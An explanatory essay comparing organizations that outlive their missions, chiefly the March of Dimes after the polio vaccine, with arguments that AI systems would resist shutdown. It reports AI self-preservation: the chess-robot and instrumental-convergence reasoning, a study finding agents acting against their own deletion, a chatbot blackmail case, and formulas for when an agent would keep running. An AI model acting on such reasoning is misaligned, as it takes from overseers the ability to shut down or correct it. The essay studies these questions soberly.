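# Organizations that outlive their missions, and whether AI systems would preserve themselves in the same way

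## The comparison between organizations and AI systems

The March of Dimes, an American charity, began as a campaign against polio. After a vaccine arrived in 1955, the charity took up another cause, and it still exists. Researchers who study organizations use it as the standard example of an organization that outlived its mission.

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have predicted behaviour that looks similar. They expect that a capable AI system with almost any task would have a reason to stop people from turning it off. Several writers have suggested that organizations already show how such systems will behave. Whether this is true depends on why organizations last. An organization may need to survive to reach its goal, but that need cannot explain why it continues after reaching it.

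### Goals, means and survival

An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to reach another goal. Someone saving up to visit a sister wants the visit for itself and the savings only to buy the ticket. "Agent" here covers people, organizations and computer programs. An organization or program has a goal in this sense if its behaviour keeps steering towards one outcome as circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings.

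A *self-maintenance goal* is a goal of continuing to exist and operate. It can be instrumental, as when a shopkeeper keeps the shop open to pay the rent, or final, as when a shopkeeper would keep it open even at a loss.

*Goal displacement* is the process by which a means, such as a rule or the organization itself, becomes an end. For example, a clerk might reject a sound application because the ink is the wrong colour. EBSCO's *Merton's Dysfunctions of Bureaucracies* summarizes the sociologist Robert K. Merton's account of how employees in bureaucracies come to follow rules at the expense of the organization's goals. A forum essay, *Subsuming Purpose, Part 1*, describes how a charity can undergo goal displacement without anyone deciding to abandon its purpose. The charity promotes a good fundraiser. Having specialized in fundraising, the fundraiser probably thinks it matters more than other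 kinds of work, and so promotes other fundraisers. Colleagues who care more about the charitable purpose protest, and then leave or lose influence.

*Succession of goals* occurs when an organization adopts a new goal after reaching its old one or after the old one becomes irrelevant. For example, parents might band together to get a crossing outside a school, get it, and then start campaigning for a playground. Displacement, by contrast, can begin while the original goal is still far off.

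### Why an AI system might resist being turned off

The AI side of the comparison goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including self-protection. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a later version of the argument, illustrates the reasoning with a chess robot. The robot has a utility function, a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is, which rises with every game it wins against a good player. A future in which someone has unplugged the robot scores very low because the robot wins no games. A system that picks the actions with the highest expected score will therefore act to prevent the unplugging, even though no one programmed it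 to protect itself. The same calculation gives the robot a reason to guard its resources and to resist anyone who wants it to play checkers as well, since that would leave less time for chess.

The idea's usual name, *instrumental convergence*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future has a reason to preserve itself, because if it still exists later, it can act to achieve that goal. It need not value its own survival. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) repeats the point for engineers and adds that the behaviour does not come from a survival instinct.

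In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom drew a much stronger conclusion, that catastrophe for humanity is the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine. J. Dmitri Gallow examined that step in *Instrumental Divergence*, using decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Gallow found that even when an agent's desires are chosen at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its current desires.

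Bostrom holds that keeping one's final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can switch bodies or make exact copies of itself, so an AI system may have little reason to protect one particular copy as long as something with the same goals keeps running. Omohundro agrees that losing one copy matters less when there are many, but he expects each copy to protect itself anyway, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

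The March of Dimes kept its organization and changed its goal, which instrumental convergence does not predict, at least in its simple form. Omohundro does allow for systems that accept altered goals under threat. A very poor system might take payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would prefer a partial change of goals to destruction. But these systems give up part of their original goals to save the rest, and a charity whose disease has been beaten has little of its original goal left to save.

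*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says the main reason to expect self-preservation in AI is that surviving helps a system achieve its other goals, but notes that people might also build it in on purpose. Some might do so because they would be happy to see machines replace humanity, others because they want something more human-like to talk to. A system built that way could have survival as a final goal, which would remain after it finished its task.

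### The argument from organizations

Writers who liken organizations to AI rarely spell out the inference. In full it runs as follows:

1. Organizations pursue goals.
2. They reliably come to pursue their own survival.
3. They do so for reasons that apply to anything that pursues goals.
4. Therefore capable AI systems will come to pursue their own survival too.

Case histories can support the claim that organizations pursue goals. Founders usually write down an organization's purpose, and historians can compare its later conduct with that document. The two seldom match perfectly, because members have purposes of their own, but few people would reject the whole argument for that reason.

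The word "reliably" needs numbers to support it. The popular form of the claim is an adage, the Shirky principle, which holds that institutions tend to preserve the problem they exist to solve. According to Effectiviology's *The Shirky Principle*, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly coined it in a 2010 blog post, drawing on the talks and writing of the scholar Clay Shirky. The adage is not evidence of how often this happens. Organizations that did their job and closed are easy to overlook, and generalizing only from those that still exist is survivorship bias. Settling the question requires a count that includes the closures, along with evidence on what happens when founders or legislators set an end date in advance.

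The comparison depends mostly on whether the reasons organizations outlive their missions also apply to AI systems. If a charity carries on because its staff need their salaries, the finding would not transfer to software, which draws no salary, unless something else, such as a developer's revenue, played the same part. If it carries on because its routines have become ends in themselves, the finding transfers only if training does something comparable to an AI system. If it carries on because it can do more good by existing than by closing, the reason transfers easily, but only while there is good left to do. The comparison therefore needs evidence for each mechanism, not just evidence that organizations tend to last.

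*SurvAIval* (2026), a study of 15 agents from six developers, found self-preservation in 26% of test episodes, counting any act to prevent, delay or reverse an outcome such as the agent's own deletion. Such results can directly support the conclusion that AI systems would preserve themselves without supporting the comparison with organizations, because AI systems might protect themselves for different reasons than charities do.

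### Who has drawn the comparison

Omohundro made the comparison early, in an article for the Australian magazine *Issues* that he posted around 2012 on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems. He wrote that the chess-robot argument does not depend on the agent being a machine, and that the same drives will appear in "rational animals, humans, corporations, and political groups with ...". The remark is one sentence long, and he gives no example of an organization.

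Two science fiction writers brought the idea to a wider public in December 2017. In an essay quoted in a MetaFilter thread, *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), Ted Chiang said that Silicon Valley's picture of a superintelligent machine amounts to "no-holds-barred capitalism". Later that month, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Charles Stross described corporations as "very old, very slow AI's". Stross said that all companies, whether they make electric cars or beer or sell life insurance, share an implicit goal of generating revenue, which is as vital to them as breathing is to mammals. They usually pursue it through their stated business, but sometimes they try to change their surroundings, for instance by lobbying, so that the money comes in regardless.

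This is very close to instrumental convergence, since many different overt goals share one means. But Stross was using AI to explain corporations. He saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming soon, and his targets were business and the technology billionaires who run it. According to Boing Boing (2017), which reported the talk, Stross, Chiang and the post's author all think such people project onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally command. Citing the "slow AI" idea as evidence about real AI is circular, because its description of corporations already borrowed from the theory of AI.

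Stross also said that a typical S&P 500 company had a life span of 60 years in the 1950s and has less than 20 today, largely because companies take one another over. The blog post *The singularity already happened* disputes the claim that corporations already are a superintelligence by pointing out that they have failed to survive for very long. Short lives make it harder to argue that organizations are especially good at surviving, but they do not refute the premise that organizations try to survive.

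*Ascended Economy?*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines one automated company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade in a stable loop forever, even if no one else wanted steel or robots. The essay leaves open whether a real economy could do this, and notes that the first companies, at least, had to sell to humans. In such a loop, activity might outlast every human purpose even though no company had survival as a goal.

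Jamie Freestone, in *There is only one goal or drive*, reverses Bostrom's ordering. Freestone argues that whatever fails to keep itself going disappears before it can achieve anything else, so self-perpetuation is the only thing that deserves to be called a goal, and other behaviour persists only insofar as it helps. Freestone argues from bacteria and squid rather than organizations, and concedes that the central claim is tautological. That weakens the argument considerably. Even if things that last have traits that made them last, this tells us little about a new program that its developers run, pay for and can replace next month.

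Academic work that brings organizations and AI together has mostly addressed a different question. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on the law and economics of agency, which deal with how a principal (the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts) can guard against the agent's opportunism. It cites a remark that the problem of aligning AI is quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose using institutions to govern groups of AI agents, with monitoring, sanctions and explicit roles. Their explanation of why AI systems might preserve themselves draws on Omohundro and Bostrom, not on organizations.

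Very little has been written about the comparison itself. People make it in talks, blog posts and passing remarks, and they argue by analogy. The data on how organizations behave come from sociology and public administration, where most researchers were not thinking about AI.

### The objection from evolution

In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that fears of AI self-preservation rely too much on an analogy with living things. In organisms, all goal-directed behaviour traces back to the survival and reproduction of genes, so staying alive comes before nearly everything else. Until recently, evolved creatures were the only goal-directed agents anyone knew, so people assume that machines will be like them. Boudry's counterexample is the ordinary chess program, which has the goal of winning in a loose sense but doesn't resist a reboot when it is about to deliver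 checkmate, because its goal does not extend beyond the game or even the move. He says designers should give every AI system similarly bounded goals, which apply only while the system is running and are always subject to further instructions.

This is not quite fair to Bostrom, who warns against ascribing evolved motives to machines and whose argument relies only on means and ends. The two philosophers also disagree less than they seem to, because Bostrom's reason for self-preservation applies only to goals that extend into the future, and Boudry's chess program has no such goal. They disagree about what kind of goals AI systems will have. Boudry's claim that today's language models are "completely indifferent" to shutdown is hard to reconcile with the rate that *SurvAIval* reports, though he attributes an earlier, much-discussed case of blackmail by a chatbot to role-play. He also accepts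 that blind natural selection could well lead AI systems to resist being switched off, if they copied themselves and competed without human control.

Organizations are a useful test because much of this objection does not apply to them. People design them for a stated purpose, and they do not reproduce or inherit traits selected for survival over many generations. If they still come to protect themselves, then a goal of self-maintenance can arise without evolution by reproduction.

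Organizations are an imperfect test because they consist of people, who did evolve and who have careers and loyalties to protect. Markets also remove firms that run out of money, which is a kind of selection even without offspring. Evidence that staff kept a charity open to save their jobs would therefore not count against Boudry's position. Counterevidence would have to show a mechanism that works even when nobody inside the organization has anything to lose from its closure.

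## How the March of Dimes replaced its goal after the polio vaccine

The March of Dimes is a useful case for studying why organizations continue after achieving their goals, because its leaders spent years planning what to do after polio and kept records of their reasons. The fullest history is *Marching to a Different Mission*, by Baghdady and Maddock (2008), a case study for nonprofit managers. It relies on the foundation's archives, so it covers what the leaders told one another better than how outsiders saw them.

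### A campaign paid for in dimes

Polio, or infantile paralysis, is a viral disease that can leave people paralysed for life. President Franklin D. Roosevelt, who could not walk unaided after catching it, announced a new national foundation to fight it in September 1937. According to the National Archives' *Transcript of Statement on the New National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis*, he warned that polio would go on ruining lives unless people could control the disease and properly treat its after-effects. The foundation's purpose, according to the text at the Disability History Museum, was to "lead, direct and unify the fight on every phase of this sickness". This included caring for people already paralysed as well as preventing the disease, so a vaccine could achieve only part of that purpose.

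The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis opened in January 1938. Roosevelt picked his friend and former law partner Basil O'Connor to run it, and O'Connor stayed for more than 30 years. He built a national headquarters and 3,100 county chapters run almost entirely by volunteers. The foundation raised tens of millions of dollars in small gifts from tens of millions of Americans rather than relying on rich donors. "March of Dimes" was at first only the name of its yearly fundraising campaign.

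The money paid for virus research, training for physicians and physical therapists, public education and patients' medical bills. Time's *Medicine* column reported in 1958 that the foundation had raised $560 million in 20 years and spent $34 million, about 6% of it, on the research that led to the vaccine and other gains.

### Planning before the vaccine existed

In 1951 Jonas Salk, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh with a grant from the foundation, began developing a polio vaccine. O'Connor expected him or someone else to succeed. That year he had lunch with Melvin Glasser, a child-welfare activist and administrator he knew from the American Red Cross. O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors and said "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". He asked Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future. *Epidemics to eradication*, a history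 of polio, puts the disease's peak in the United States a year later, in 1952, with more than 21,000 paralytic cases.

Glasser joined the staff in 1953. He, O'Connor and the executive director, Raymond Barrows, asked whether the foundation would have to close or could turn its volunteers, fundraising and research to another health problem. Glasser told O'Connor that hundreds of American organizations had changed their function, but none had done so by studying first what the public was interested in and would support, and then which needs were unmet.

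In early 1954 Gallup asked a representative national sample of 2,000 people what they knew about the foundation, how much they might support work on something other than polio, and which other health problems they thought important. It also surveyed the foundation's chapter leaders and volunteers across the country.

Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research ran a second study, interviewing 234 chapter leaders. Accounts differ on who else it surveyed. Baghdady and Maddock mention 1,000 members of the general public, while the catalogue of the *Bureau of Applied Social Research records* (2025) at Columbia's Rare Book and Manuscript Library lists a postal questionnaire to 888 rank-and-file volunteers, of whom 459 replied. The bureau may well have surveyed both groups. The volunteers' replies may have overstated their loyalty, because people who return a charity's questionnaire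 are probably more attached to it than people who don't.

The two studies suggested that the foundation was the strongest voluntary health organization in the country. They also suggested that it could count on continued support for its polio work, and could probably expand into other fields if it kept its distinctive features, such as its middle-class core of volunteers and its local chapters under a national headquarters. These findings encouraged the leaders to go ahead with a new mission.

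### How the leaders chose among 16 problems

Glasser used the survey results to write 28 criteria for judging proposals. He then gathered statistics on diseases and disabling conditions, especially those that national agencies were neglecting, and found 16 urgent problems, including birth defects, alcoholism and juvenile delinquency. Members of the public, scientists and health officials also sent in suggestions, and several health agencies invited the foundation to take over their operations.

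The planning slowed for 18 months from 1954 while Glasser helped direct the field trial of Salk's vaccine, which involved 1.8 million schoolchildren. The vaccine was announced to be safe and effective on 12 April 1955, and reporters asked O'Connor what the foundation would do next. In an oral history published by Columbia University Libraries (2006), the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled him answering that mental health was the greatest single problem facing the American people and that the foundation was considering moving into that field.

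By the end of the year Glasser had a shortlist of geriatrics, mental health, arthritis and birth defects. He wrote a detailed proposal for each, which the foundation's leaders and outside experts reviewed. In November 1956 he, O'Connor, Barrows and Thomas Rivers, the architect of the foundation's virus research, met in the Bahamas to decide.

Glasser considered ageing a huge public health concern, but it failed many of his criteria. Its solution did not follow from the polio work, and it did not fit most volunteers' idea of a "citizen army against disease". Rivers feared the public would come to associate the foundation only with old age. O'Connor thought that people saw geriatrics as welfare, that the chapters would not be interested, and that there was no clear path for research.

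Mental illness was widespread but poorly defined, and little of the foundation's existing research applied to it. The leaders expected the shame and fear around mental illness to make fundraising hard. They did not know what useful work volunteers could do when so little was known about promoting mental health. They also wondered whether staff would be satisfied working with patients who took years to recover, if they recovered at all.

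The four men chose arthritis and birth defects, which looked more like polio. Both could cripple children and called for similar rehabilitation. Rivers added that a virus might cause arthritis, in which case the foundation could apply its virus research.

Some of these considerations served the public directly, such as looking for neglected problems and preferring those that research had a realistic chance of solving. Others, such as the foundation's image, the chapters' interest, tasks for volunteers and the satisfaction of staff, concerned whether the existing organization would keep running. One essential criterion was that the new problem should threaten people in every region and every social class. The reason given was that such a problem suited "the strategy of the small gift and the broad base", rather than that it reflected greater need. The preference for problems that fitted the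 foundation's expertise served both the public and the organization, because a team that understands viruses may do more good by continuing to work on them, and doing so also keeps the team together.

The decision against mental health shows how much the organization's existing operations influenced its choice of a new goal. O'Connor had reportedly called mental health the country's greatest problem, but nineteen months later he and his colleagues turned it down. In the objections that Baghdady and Maddock report, nobody disputed that the problem was serious. Lasker called the decision "a great shame" and said she did not know what had changed O'Connor's mind, though she was not a neutral witness, because she had urged him to enter the field. Not all the objections were self-serving, since money spent on a problem that nobody knows how to research may achieve very little.

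### A new mission and a falling income

Arthritis already had a charity, the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation, which was founded in May 1948, according to the Arthritis Foundation's list of milestones. The charity twice approached O'Connor about a merger, and the two sides initially agreed. Its local chapters then overruled their national officials and voted to stay separate, citing differences in structure and methods. They asked O'Connor to keep out of arthritis for a year while talks continued. He replied that there was plenty left to do and that "individual diseases are not the personal property of individual organizations".

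O'Connor announced his plans on 22 July 1958 in the ballroom of the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York, after what Time's *Medicine* column described as a "roar of speculation". Shortly before, he had said that they had been "many years in the making". The organization would now be called the National Foundation, and it would keep fighting polio while adding arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and central nervous system disorders. The March of Dimes's own published history simplifies the change by giving the new mission as the prevention of birth defects alone. A 1959 campaign notice preserved by Utah Digital Newspapers promises an immediate attack on both arthritis and birth defects.

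O'Connor described the new organization as a force "flexible enough to meet new health problems as they arise". Glasser's essential criteria had also included a broader programme than the one on polio. Nobody could finish a mission this open-ended, so no vaccine could make the foundation obsolete again.

Donors were unenthusiastic about the new goal. Contributions had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and had fallen sharply since the vaccine. The foundation's revenue in 1958 was $35 million. Contributions kept falling until the mid-1960s and did not regain their 1954 level until the 1980s. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so purchasing power took even longer to recover. O'Connor noted that the "decline in income paralleled the decline in polio incidence". The public thought polio was over and saw arthritis as an inevitable part of old age. Most people knew little about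 birth defects, because families tended to keep affected children at home or in institutions.

By 1959 chapters in half of the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. In its 1959 campaign notice, the March of Dimes promised to provide for polio patients as long as they needed care and rehabilitation, but O'Connor ended that aid in 1960. The same year he ordered chapters to send 25% of their net campaign income to a new research fund at headquarters, and he committed the foundation to helping build and run the Salk Institute, a research centre in California. Headquarters merged chapters to save money, despite their resistance, and more volunteers left than the leaders had expected. O'Connor cleared the hospital debt over several years by moving money from chapters with surpluses to those in deficit.

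When the foundation ended patient aid, it gave up an unfinished part of its old mission while it was starting on a new one. Roosevelt had asked for proper treatment of polio's after-effects, and thousands of people were still living with them. This complicates the usual story that the foundation reached its goal and then needed another. O'Connor had few options, because the chapters could not pay the bills they already had, but he protected the research budget when he might have put patient aid first.

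### Handing over arthritis

The foundation had no expertise in either of its new fields, so O'Connor hired specialists. William Clark, a rheumatologist, became director of medical care. Virginia Apgar, an anaesthesiologist who had devised the standard score for assessing newborn babies, took charge of research on birth defects. Clark proposed a network of special centres in major hospitals, where doctors from several specialities would treat each patient together. A doctor who met O'Connor in 1959 recalls in a memoir, *A peripatetic pediatrician's journey into pediatric rheumatology*, that O'Connor told a group not to be shy about moving forward, and that Clark quickly began setting up centres for children with arthritis afterwards.

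By late 1964 the foundation supported 27 arthritis centres and 51 birth defects centres. Hundreds of chapters pooled scarce funds to help establish them, because the centres gave volunteers something tangible to offer their communities, just as aid to polio patients once had. Apgar toured the country explaining birth defects to the public and to the foundation's own volunteers.

The older arthritis charity resented the competition. Some of its representatives told the press that the National Foundation was uncooperative and believed it could "do the job alone, without any help". In 1963 the older charity's parent body, the American Rheumatism Association, opened talks between the two charities. It argued that having more than one organization in the field would confuse the public, duplicate effort and expense, and divide people's loyalty.

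O'Connor agreed to give up his arthritis programme if a suitable agency could take it on. In 1964 the older charity reorganized as the Arthritis Foundation, with Clark as its president. O'Connor said his organization had given the arthritis fight "the leadership it needed to get it on solid ground".

The National Foundation now concentrated on birth defects, and its 1965 campaign brought the first rise in contributions in a decade. Baghdady and Maddock plausibly attribute the rise to the narrower mission, but the foundation had also increased its publicity on birth defects and begun training volunteers for the new cause. Apgar's years of touring may also have helped. One year's rise isn't enough to tell which of these mattered most.

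### Sills's explanation

The sociologist David Sills, one of the Columbia researchers, published a book on why the foundation would survive its success, *The Volunteers*, in 1957, before the foundation announced its new goal. He later summarized the book's argument in his half of *Voluntary Associations*, an encyclopedia article by Banton and Sills.

He started from the sociologist Peter Blau's study of two government agencies, which introduced the term "succession of goals". Blau found that the agencies did not stick rigidly to their old routines. He reasoned that "the attainment of organizational objectives generates a strain toward finding new objectives", because an organization without a goal cannot motivate its members or justify its existence.

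Blau's argument explains why an organization would need a new goal, but not why members who joined for the old one would accept the replacement. Sills expected the foundation to adjust successfully because it had already turned "into something other than a special purpose association", a change he attributed largely to its volunteers. Anderson's review of Sills's book, *The Volunteers*, says that a central concern is how members help to shape an organization's character and future. Sills thought the volunteers had come to value the organization for more than its work on polio, which gave them a reason to stay once the disease was beaten. Because they were unpaid, this explanation does not depend on anyone protecting a salary.

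The book draws heavily on the foundation's own planning research. The Columbia catalogue describes it as a revised version of the bureau's 1954 report on whether volunteers and the public would support a programme on something other than polio. The same 234 interviews with chapter leaders therefore informed both Sills's forecast and O'Connor's decision. The forecast helped to bring about what it predicted, since the survey results gave the leaders the confidence to go on, though this does not make the findings wrong. The forecast was also less bold than the book's publication date suggests. Sills drafted the book between 1954 and 1956, and the leaders picked arthritis and birth defects in November 1956, before it appeared.

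Sills wrote in the encyclopedia article that events had proved him right, since in 1967 the foundation was still a successful health charity, now working on birth defects. He was right about the outcome, but his explanation for it is weaker. In 1960 many chapters still regarded themselves as part of "the Polio Foundation", and the loss of volunteers is hard to explain if they had already transformed the foundation into something broader. The volunteers who stayed and raised money for the new centres fit his explanation better.

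Central control may have mattered as much as the volunteers' attachment. Sills distinguished "corporate-type" national organizations from "federation-type" ones. The arthritis charity behaved like a federation when its chapters voted down a merger that its national officials had accepted. O'Connor's headquarters, by contrast, could merge chapters and claim a quarter of their income, and it kept to the new mission during years when many local members disliked the change.

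Finding a new goal does not guarantee survival. Banton and Sills's article compares four other organizations that had to adapt when circumstances changed. The YMCA did well after shifting its emphasis from evangelism to social and athletic activities, as did the American Red Cross after adding public health work and a blood donor programme. The Townsend Organization, which had campaigned for national pensions during the Depression, turned to recreation for the elderly and supported itself through retail sales, but its membership fell sharply. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, whose members had tried to persuade poorer people to give up alcohol, turned to denouncing middle-class drinking and became "an organization in retreat". Sills warned that four case studies were too few to show when adaptation works.

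### Self-protection or sensible reuse

O'Connor defended the decision to continue by saying it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people" to discontinue an organization with such experience, talent, popularity, community ties and scientific knowledge. This is a form of the general argument that a capable organization should be kept ready for future work, and later management writers have largely accepted it. The Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal*, for instance, describes officials who used their organization and resources to refocus on birth defects instead of celebrating and disbanding.

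A good deal of evidence supports him. The foundation had just paid for one of the great successes of modern medicine, and other agencies were asking it to run their operations. Its leaders looked for neglected problems and had outside experts review their proposals. Donors could stop giving, and many did. Birth defects would also have been a strange choice for people who cared only about income. O'Connor said of the cause that "we were aiming at a hidden target". But Baghdady and Maddock conclude that the leaders did not foresee how hard it would be to win over volunteers and the public, so the leaders may have made a poor commercial choice by mistake rather than out of principle.

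On the other reading, the leaders were protecting the organization. In his remark about General Motors, O'Connor treated polio as a product line that the foundation, like a firm, had to replace. He and his colleagues did ask whether they had to close, but most of their research concerned what else the foundation could do and who would pay for it. Many of their objections to taking on geriatrics or mental health were about keeping donors, volunteers and staff. When money ran short, they kept the organization going but dropped the patients it had been set up to help.

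The dispute over arthritis is the best test of the two readings, because another charity was already doing the work. Time described it as a fight over which foundation had "the franchise" to help the sick. O'Connor was right that no charity owns a disease, but patients might have gained more from a stronger first organization than from a second one. The 1964 settlement produced the single national agency that the American Rheumatism Association had wanted, which suggests that the complaint about duplication had merit. It counts in O'Connor's favour that he gave the programme up, but it was one of several, he did so while income was still falling, and the foundation itself was never at stake.

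The evidence best fits the view that the leaders more or less took the foundation's survival for granted, then chose conscientiously among the missions it was equipped to carry out. Whether that counts as self-protection depends on their ultimate goal. If they wanted to defeat polio, as the founding statement said, most of their reasons for continuing were unrelated to that goal. If they wanted to improve Americans' health, fighting polio was only one way to do that, and much work remained.

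### The foundation today

The organization later took the name of its old fundraising campaign, becoming the March of Dimes Birth Defects Foundation, probably in 1976. Baghdady and Maddock give that date in their text but 1979 in a chart, and Arizona State University's account also gives 1976. In 2007 the organization shortened its name to the March of Dimes Foundation.

The mission has kept widening since the 1960s. In the 1970s the foundation moved from birth defects towards healthy pregnancy in general, and called for regional networks of intensive care units for newborns. In 2003 it launched a campaign to cut the rate of premature birth in the United States by at least 15% by 2010, and in 2005 it added prematurity to its formal mission. The rate kept rising, and in 2008 the foundation extended the campaign to 2020. It had 52 chapters in 2008, down from 3,100 in 1958, but reported more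 than 3 million volunteers, up from 80,000, and revenue of more than $244 million.

Today the March of Dimes describes its aim as a world of "healthy moms and strong babies". It funds medical research, teaches women about pregnancy, lobbies governments and supports families with babies in intensive care.

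## Reasons to survive before and after a goal is reached

The instrumental argument for self-preservation assumes that an agent has not yet reached its goal. If an agent wants only to end polio, the argument applies in full while the disease is spreading. Once nobody can catch polio any more, the agent can do nothing more to advance its goal, so it has little instrumental reason to preserve itself.

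Supporters of the argument usually have an unfinished task in mind. Chin's example is a chess program in the middle of a game, whose reason to stay switched on ends at checkmate.

Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It should not stop to gather resources or improve its own mind, because that would only delay the delivery. The example also applies to survival, since the agent has to last until it reaches your door but loses nothing if you unplug it afterward.

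### Goals that end and goals of upkeep

A *completable goal* is one that an agent can finish, such as delivering the milk or developing a vaccine. A *goal of upkeep* is to keep things a certain way, such as keeping a disease away or a house warm. An agent can never finish a goal of upkeep, because heating the house today won't keep it warm next winter. The agent therefore has the same reason to survive every year. Goals of accumulation, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, also give an agent a continuing reason to survive, because there is always another digit. *Instrumental Convergence*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a superintelligent AI with open-ended preferences like these, which nothing could fully satisfy.

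The same words can describe either sort of goal. "End polio" might mean developing a vaccine, which somebody can finish. It might also mean making sure nobody ever catches the disease again, which is upkeep, because the babies born each year need protection.

The March of Dimes had a goal that could be at least partly completed, and replaced it with the health of mothers and babies, which requires ongoing work. It therefore has an instrumental reason to exist today, since next year's babies will need help too. But that reason cannot explain why its leaders adopted the new mission, because it applied only after they had adopted it.

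People give AI systems both tasks that can be completed, such as proving a theorem, and tasks of upkeep, such as watching a server for break-ins. Proving the theorem may be much harder, but it gives the system a reason to keep running only until the proof is finished, whereas watching the server gives it a permanent reason. A task's ambition is therefore a poor guide to how long the system has a reason to keep running.

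### Doubt about whether the goal is reached

An agent that has probably reached its goal may still want to stay on in case it has not. Let *p* be the probability that the goal is done, *q* the chance that the agent could put things right if it is not, *V* the value of the goal to the agent, and *c* the cost of staying on. If the goal is done, staying on gains nothing. If it is not done, which has probability 1 − *p*, staying on gives the agent a chance *q* of gaining *V*. The agent therefore stays when

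(1 − *p*) × *q* × *V* > *c*

Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it has achieved its goal, would have a 50% chance of fixing any remaining problem, and values the goal at 100. Staying on is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5. If the drawbacks of staying on amount to 1, the agent shuts down. If they amount to 0.1, it stays on until it is more than 99.8% sure. If there are no drawbacks, it stays on as long as it has any doubt.

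If the goal had certainly not been reached, staying on would have been worth 50. Because success is nearly certain, staying on is worth a hundredth of that, which still leaves a small reason to survive. That reason is even weaker if somebody else would notice and fix the problem, because *q* should count only what this agent adds.

For a charity, *c* includes salaries, rent and the good that donors' money could have done elsewhere. An AI system also costs money to run, but the operator pays. The inequality uses costs as the agent counts them, and an agent with a single goal would count the operator's electricity bill only if it set back that goal. It is also hard for the agent to be certain that it has reached its goal, since the milk might have gone to the wrong door. A single-minded AI system with a goal that can be completed could therefore have a slight reason to keep running indefinitely.

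Because this reason to survive is weak, almost anything else the agent cares about would outweigh it. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that arguments for instrumental convergence tend to leave out such competing values. He writes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. In the inequality, values like these add to *c*. An agent that cared even slightly about not wasting its operator's money would switch itself off soon after reaching its goal.

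A request to stop can also change whether staying on is worthwhile. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that when people ask an agent to shut down, they give it information about what will happen if it carries on. He is writing about catastrophes, but the same is true of finished work. If the person who ordered the milk says that it has arrived, the agent might go from 99% to 99.9% sure that it has. The benefit of staying on then falls to 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 the agent loses by doing so. The request won't have this effect if the agent thinks the person is mistaken or lying.

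The inequality depends on the assumption that an act promotes a goal only by raising the chance of reaching it. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis needs some account of what promoting a goal means, and there are others besides this one. On the account used here, survival promotes a goal less as success becomes more certain.

Doubt about whether polio was beaten could have justified a smaller charity that watched for outbreaks and looked after people already paralysed. It was no reason for the March of Dimes to take up arthritis, and it is hard to reconcile with the decision to end patient aid in 1960.

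### Keeping capacity for a new use

An agent that has finished its work may still be useful for something else. Closing it saves the cost of running it, but if a new use comes up, somebody has to build a replacement. It is worth keeping the agent when

chance of a new use × cost of rebuilding > cost of upkeep

Suppose a flood-rescue team costs 2 a year to maintain and would cost 30 to rebuild. If there is a 10% chance each year that the county will need it, keeping it saves an expected 3 a year, which is more than the upkeep. At a 5% chance it saves only 1.5, and the county should disband it. The rebuilding figure has to include the harm a flood could do while the county recruits a new team, which may be most of the total. The calculation also assumes that the new use would be worth rebuilding the team for.

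O'Connor made this kind of argument for continuing after the vaccine. But it gives the principal a reason to keep the agent, and gives the agent a reason to survive only if the agent values the new use. The county wants a rescue team because it wants to save people from future floods. An agent that cared only about last spring's flood would not care about the next one, and an agent that wanted only to end polio would not care whether anybody cured arthritis.

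The agent can also abuse the calculation if it decides what counts as a new use. The leaders of the March of Dimes looked for a need and found 16. A capable organization can always find some problem to work on, so leaders who search for one can push the probability of a new use close to 1. Their principals, here the donors and the public, should ask whether they would pay to build such an organization for that purpose if it did not exist. This tests whether avoiding the cost of rebuilding is a real saving.

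### Restarting an AI system

Rebuilding an organization that has closed is slow and costly. Its staff have found other jobs, its volunteers have lost touch, and its replacement would have to earn the public's trust. O'Connor's 3,100 county chapters had taken years to build.

A trained AI model, by contrast, is a large file of numbers. Its operator can save the file, switch off the machines and load it again when a new use comes up. If the flood-rescue team were a program that cost 0.1 to restart instead of 30 to rebuild, a 10% chance of needing it would justify spending only 0.01 a year on upkeep. O'Connor's argument therefore gives the operator a good reason to keep the file, since training a replacement could be expensive, but hardly any reason to keep the program running.

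An AI system may still lose something when it is shut down and restarted. Its working notes, including half-finished plans and what it has learned about its users, disappear unless the operator saves them. Its passwords may have expired, the programs it worked with may have changed, and the people who knew how to use it may have left. Its knowledge of the world will be out of date, although that would also be true if it had kept running without new information. Even a one-minute pause could matter for a system that controls a power grid. Operators can prevent many of these losses by planning the shutdown, but the more an AI system depends on the people and equipment around it, the more restarting it resembles rebuilding an organization.

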